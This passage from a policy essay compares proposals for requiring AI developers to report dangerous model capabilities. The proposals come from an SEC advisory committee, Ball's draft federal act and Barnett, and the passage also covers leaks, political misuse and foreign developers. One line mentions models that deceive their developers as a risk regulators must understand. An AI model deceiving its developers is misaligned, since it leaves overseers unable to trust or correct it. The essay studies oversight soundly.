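In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend new guidance on what companies disclose about AI, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The committee advises the agency but cannot make rules. Under its recommendation, companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe any board oversight of its use, and report any material effects on their operations and customers. Free Writings & Perspectives notes that the committee wanted to add these disclosures to existing sections of company reports instead of creating a new one.

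The SEC Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation was written for every company that uses AI, and investors would learn little from it about what a developer's unreleased model could do. Like the approach of Strauss and colleagues, it bases disclosure on effects on the business. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) criticises it for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks of using AI.

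Even this modest proposal met resistance. SEC chair Paul Atkins said that existing rules already require companies to report material effects, and that the agency should not write detailed requirements for every "new thing". Commissioner Hester Peirce doubted that companies using AI in different ways should have to describe it the same way. She also thought that asking about board oversight could push companies to set up committees they did not need. One member who voted against the recommendation said it went in the opposite direction from the SEC.

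These objections are reasonable against a questionnaire for thousands of companies, but weaker against a narrow duty on a handful of developers to report dangerous abilities. Existing rules do not clearly require such reports, even when the danger to outsiders is large.

### Treating a threshold finding as an incident

Dean W. Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, proposed a federal law that would close the gap in SB 53 most directly. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include "first-time attainment" of a dangerous-capability threshold in the developer's own framework, even if nobody was hurt and the developer had not released the model.

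However, the draft lets each developer specify in its framework whom it will notify and how soon. The framework must set some time limit for reporting, but one company could choose three days and another three months. The word "attainment" is also ambiguous. OpenAI could have said that Astra reached its threshold only on 1 September, when the company's conclusion became firm. A later model that crossed the same threshold might not count as an attainment, even if it was much more dangerous.

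The draft would apply to developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years. The Federal Trade Commission could seek penalties and court orders. For three years, states could not adopt or enforce certain new duties on developers, including requirements to disclose what their models can do. This might suspend parts of SB 53, so California could lose its quarterly summaries in exchange for reports whose timing the developers chose.

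In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argues for compulsory reporting. His reason is different: governments may one day want to restrain AI development and need to know when to do so. He recommends that they require developers to report incidents, their stocks of computing hardware and their models' capabilities. Governments could also station inspectors permanently at developers, as the US does at nuclear power plants.

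On this view, a report that arrives after training may come too late, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Before training a model, developers would have to report what they expected it to be able to do. *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests considering such forecasts too. Barnett does not set a deadline or a penalty, and he concedes that it is hard to translate test scores into a level of risk.

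### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Delay before the public knows | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Left open | Left open | Governments; other developers and experts for risks and safeguards | No public report proposed | Loss of a deposit, or legal penalties |
| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | Evidence of a dangerous dual-use ability | Left to Congress; 72 hours cited as a precedent | Government coordinator, then defenders | Long enough for defenders to respond | Left to Congress |
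| Charnock and colleagues | Significant change in internal use | At least every 90 days | Public summary; details to regulators and evaluators | Short, for some sensitive facts | None of its own |
| Investor Advisory Committee | Material effects of using AI | Existing SEC reports | Investors | No separate rule | Existing securities law |
| Ball | First time a model reaches a threshold | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Federal Trade Commission penalties and court orders |
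| Barnett | Not specified | Not specified | Governments | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the proposals includes all three of a trigger based on a threshold finding, a fixed deadline and a named recipient. Ball's draft has the clearest trigger, and *Coordinated Disclosure* gives the fullest account of who would receive a report and what they would do with it.

### Leaks and political misuse

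An agency that collects reports on the most dangerous models would be an obvious target for spies, and the best protection is to send it less information. The agency needs to know that a model has crossed a threshold, what kind of danger it poses and who can use it, but not how to reproduce the result. Specialists could inspect the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that developers tell only some parts of a government about the most dangerous abilities.

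Officials could also misuse a report, for example by restricting a company whose managers had criticised the president while sparing a friendlier one. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic showed how quickly a government can force a product off the market. Ball's draft would let agencies use reports only for law enforcement, regulation and national security, but these purposes are broad enough to cover such an order.

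*Coordinated Disclosure* lists several agencies that could house the coordinator but doesn't choose one. It notes that companies might worry less about reporting to the US AI Safety Institute, because the institute was part of a standards agency, not a regulator. That would help only if the agency could refuse some requests from the rest of the government. Requiring officials to justify any restriction in writing, subject to court review, would probably protect developers better. Legal protection for honest reporting should stop people from using the report itself against the developer, but not stop the government from acting on a real danger.

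### Expertise and vague reports

An agency needs to understand a report to do much with it. Kolt and colleagues say governments still have to develop this ability, which will take time and skilled staff. Fifteen people could not repeat every developer's tests, but they could read the reports, ask questions and send each report to the right specialists. Health agencies know about pathogens and CISA knows about cyberattacks, but no agency has long experience with models that deceive their developers, so the coordinator would need its own experts on such models.

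Developers might also write reports too vague to use. Free Writings & Perspectives relays Peirce's worry that uniform requirements produce boilerplate, and the generic risk factors in companies' annual reports suggest she is right. Confidential reports can be more specific, because the developer has less to fear from competitors and the press. A standard form would also help. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework already lists information the company may share with a government, including how it designed a test, what the results were and whether they held up under further checks. A law could require developers to report this kind of information, along with the date of the first high score.

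*Coordinated Disclosure* warns of the opposite problem, that developers afraid of penalties might report everything. It cites the US hotline for images of child sexual abuse, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. A precise definition of what to report would reduce this risk, but many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

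### Small, unlisted and foreign developers

Most of these proposals would spare small companies, either explicitly or because few small companies build the most advanced models. This keeps costs down, but a small developer can still create something dangerous. *Coordinated Disclosure* gives the example of improvements to a freely available biology tool that make it much better at designing pathogens. Training also gets cheaper, so many other developers may later be able to produce an ability that only the largest companies can produce today. A law could require quarterly reports only from large developers and require every developer to file a short report after a serious finding, which would cost a small company far less than reporting quarterly.

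A duty based on securities law would not cover OpenAI if it is still private, and any developer could avoid the duty by not going public. A duty based on AI law would not have this weakness because it can cover private companies, as SB 53 does.

A US disclosure rule would be harder to apply to foreign developers. The US could require a report from any company that sells access to its models in America, much as the EU does for its own market. But it could not easily learn about a model that a Chinese company kept for its own use. Barnett recommends that the US and China exchange information about their internal AI capabilities, partly to build trust for a later agreement. However, neither country could easily verify what the other sent.

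This gap limits what a national duty can achieve, but it also makes early reports from American developers more useful. If foreign developers are a few months behind, officials can use a threshold finding in the US to forecast what those developers will soon be able to do, and start preparing for models that will never be reported to them.
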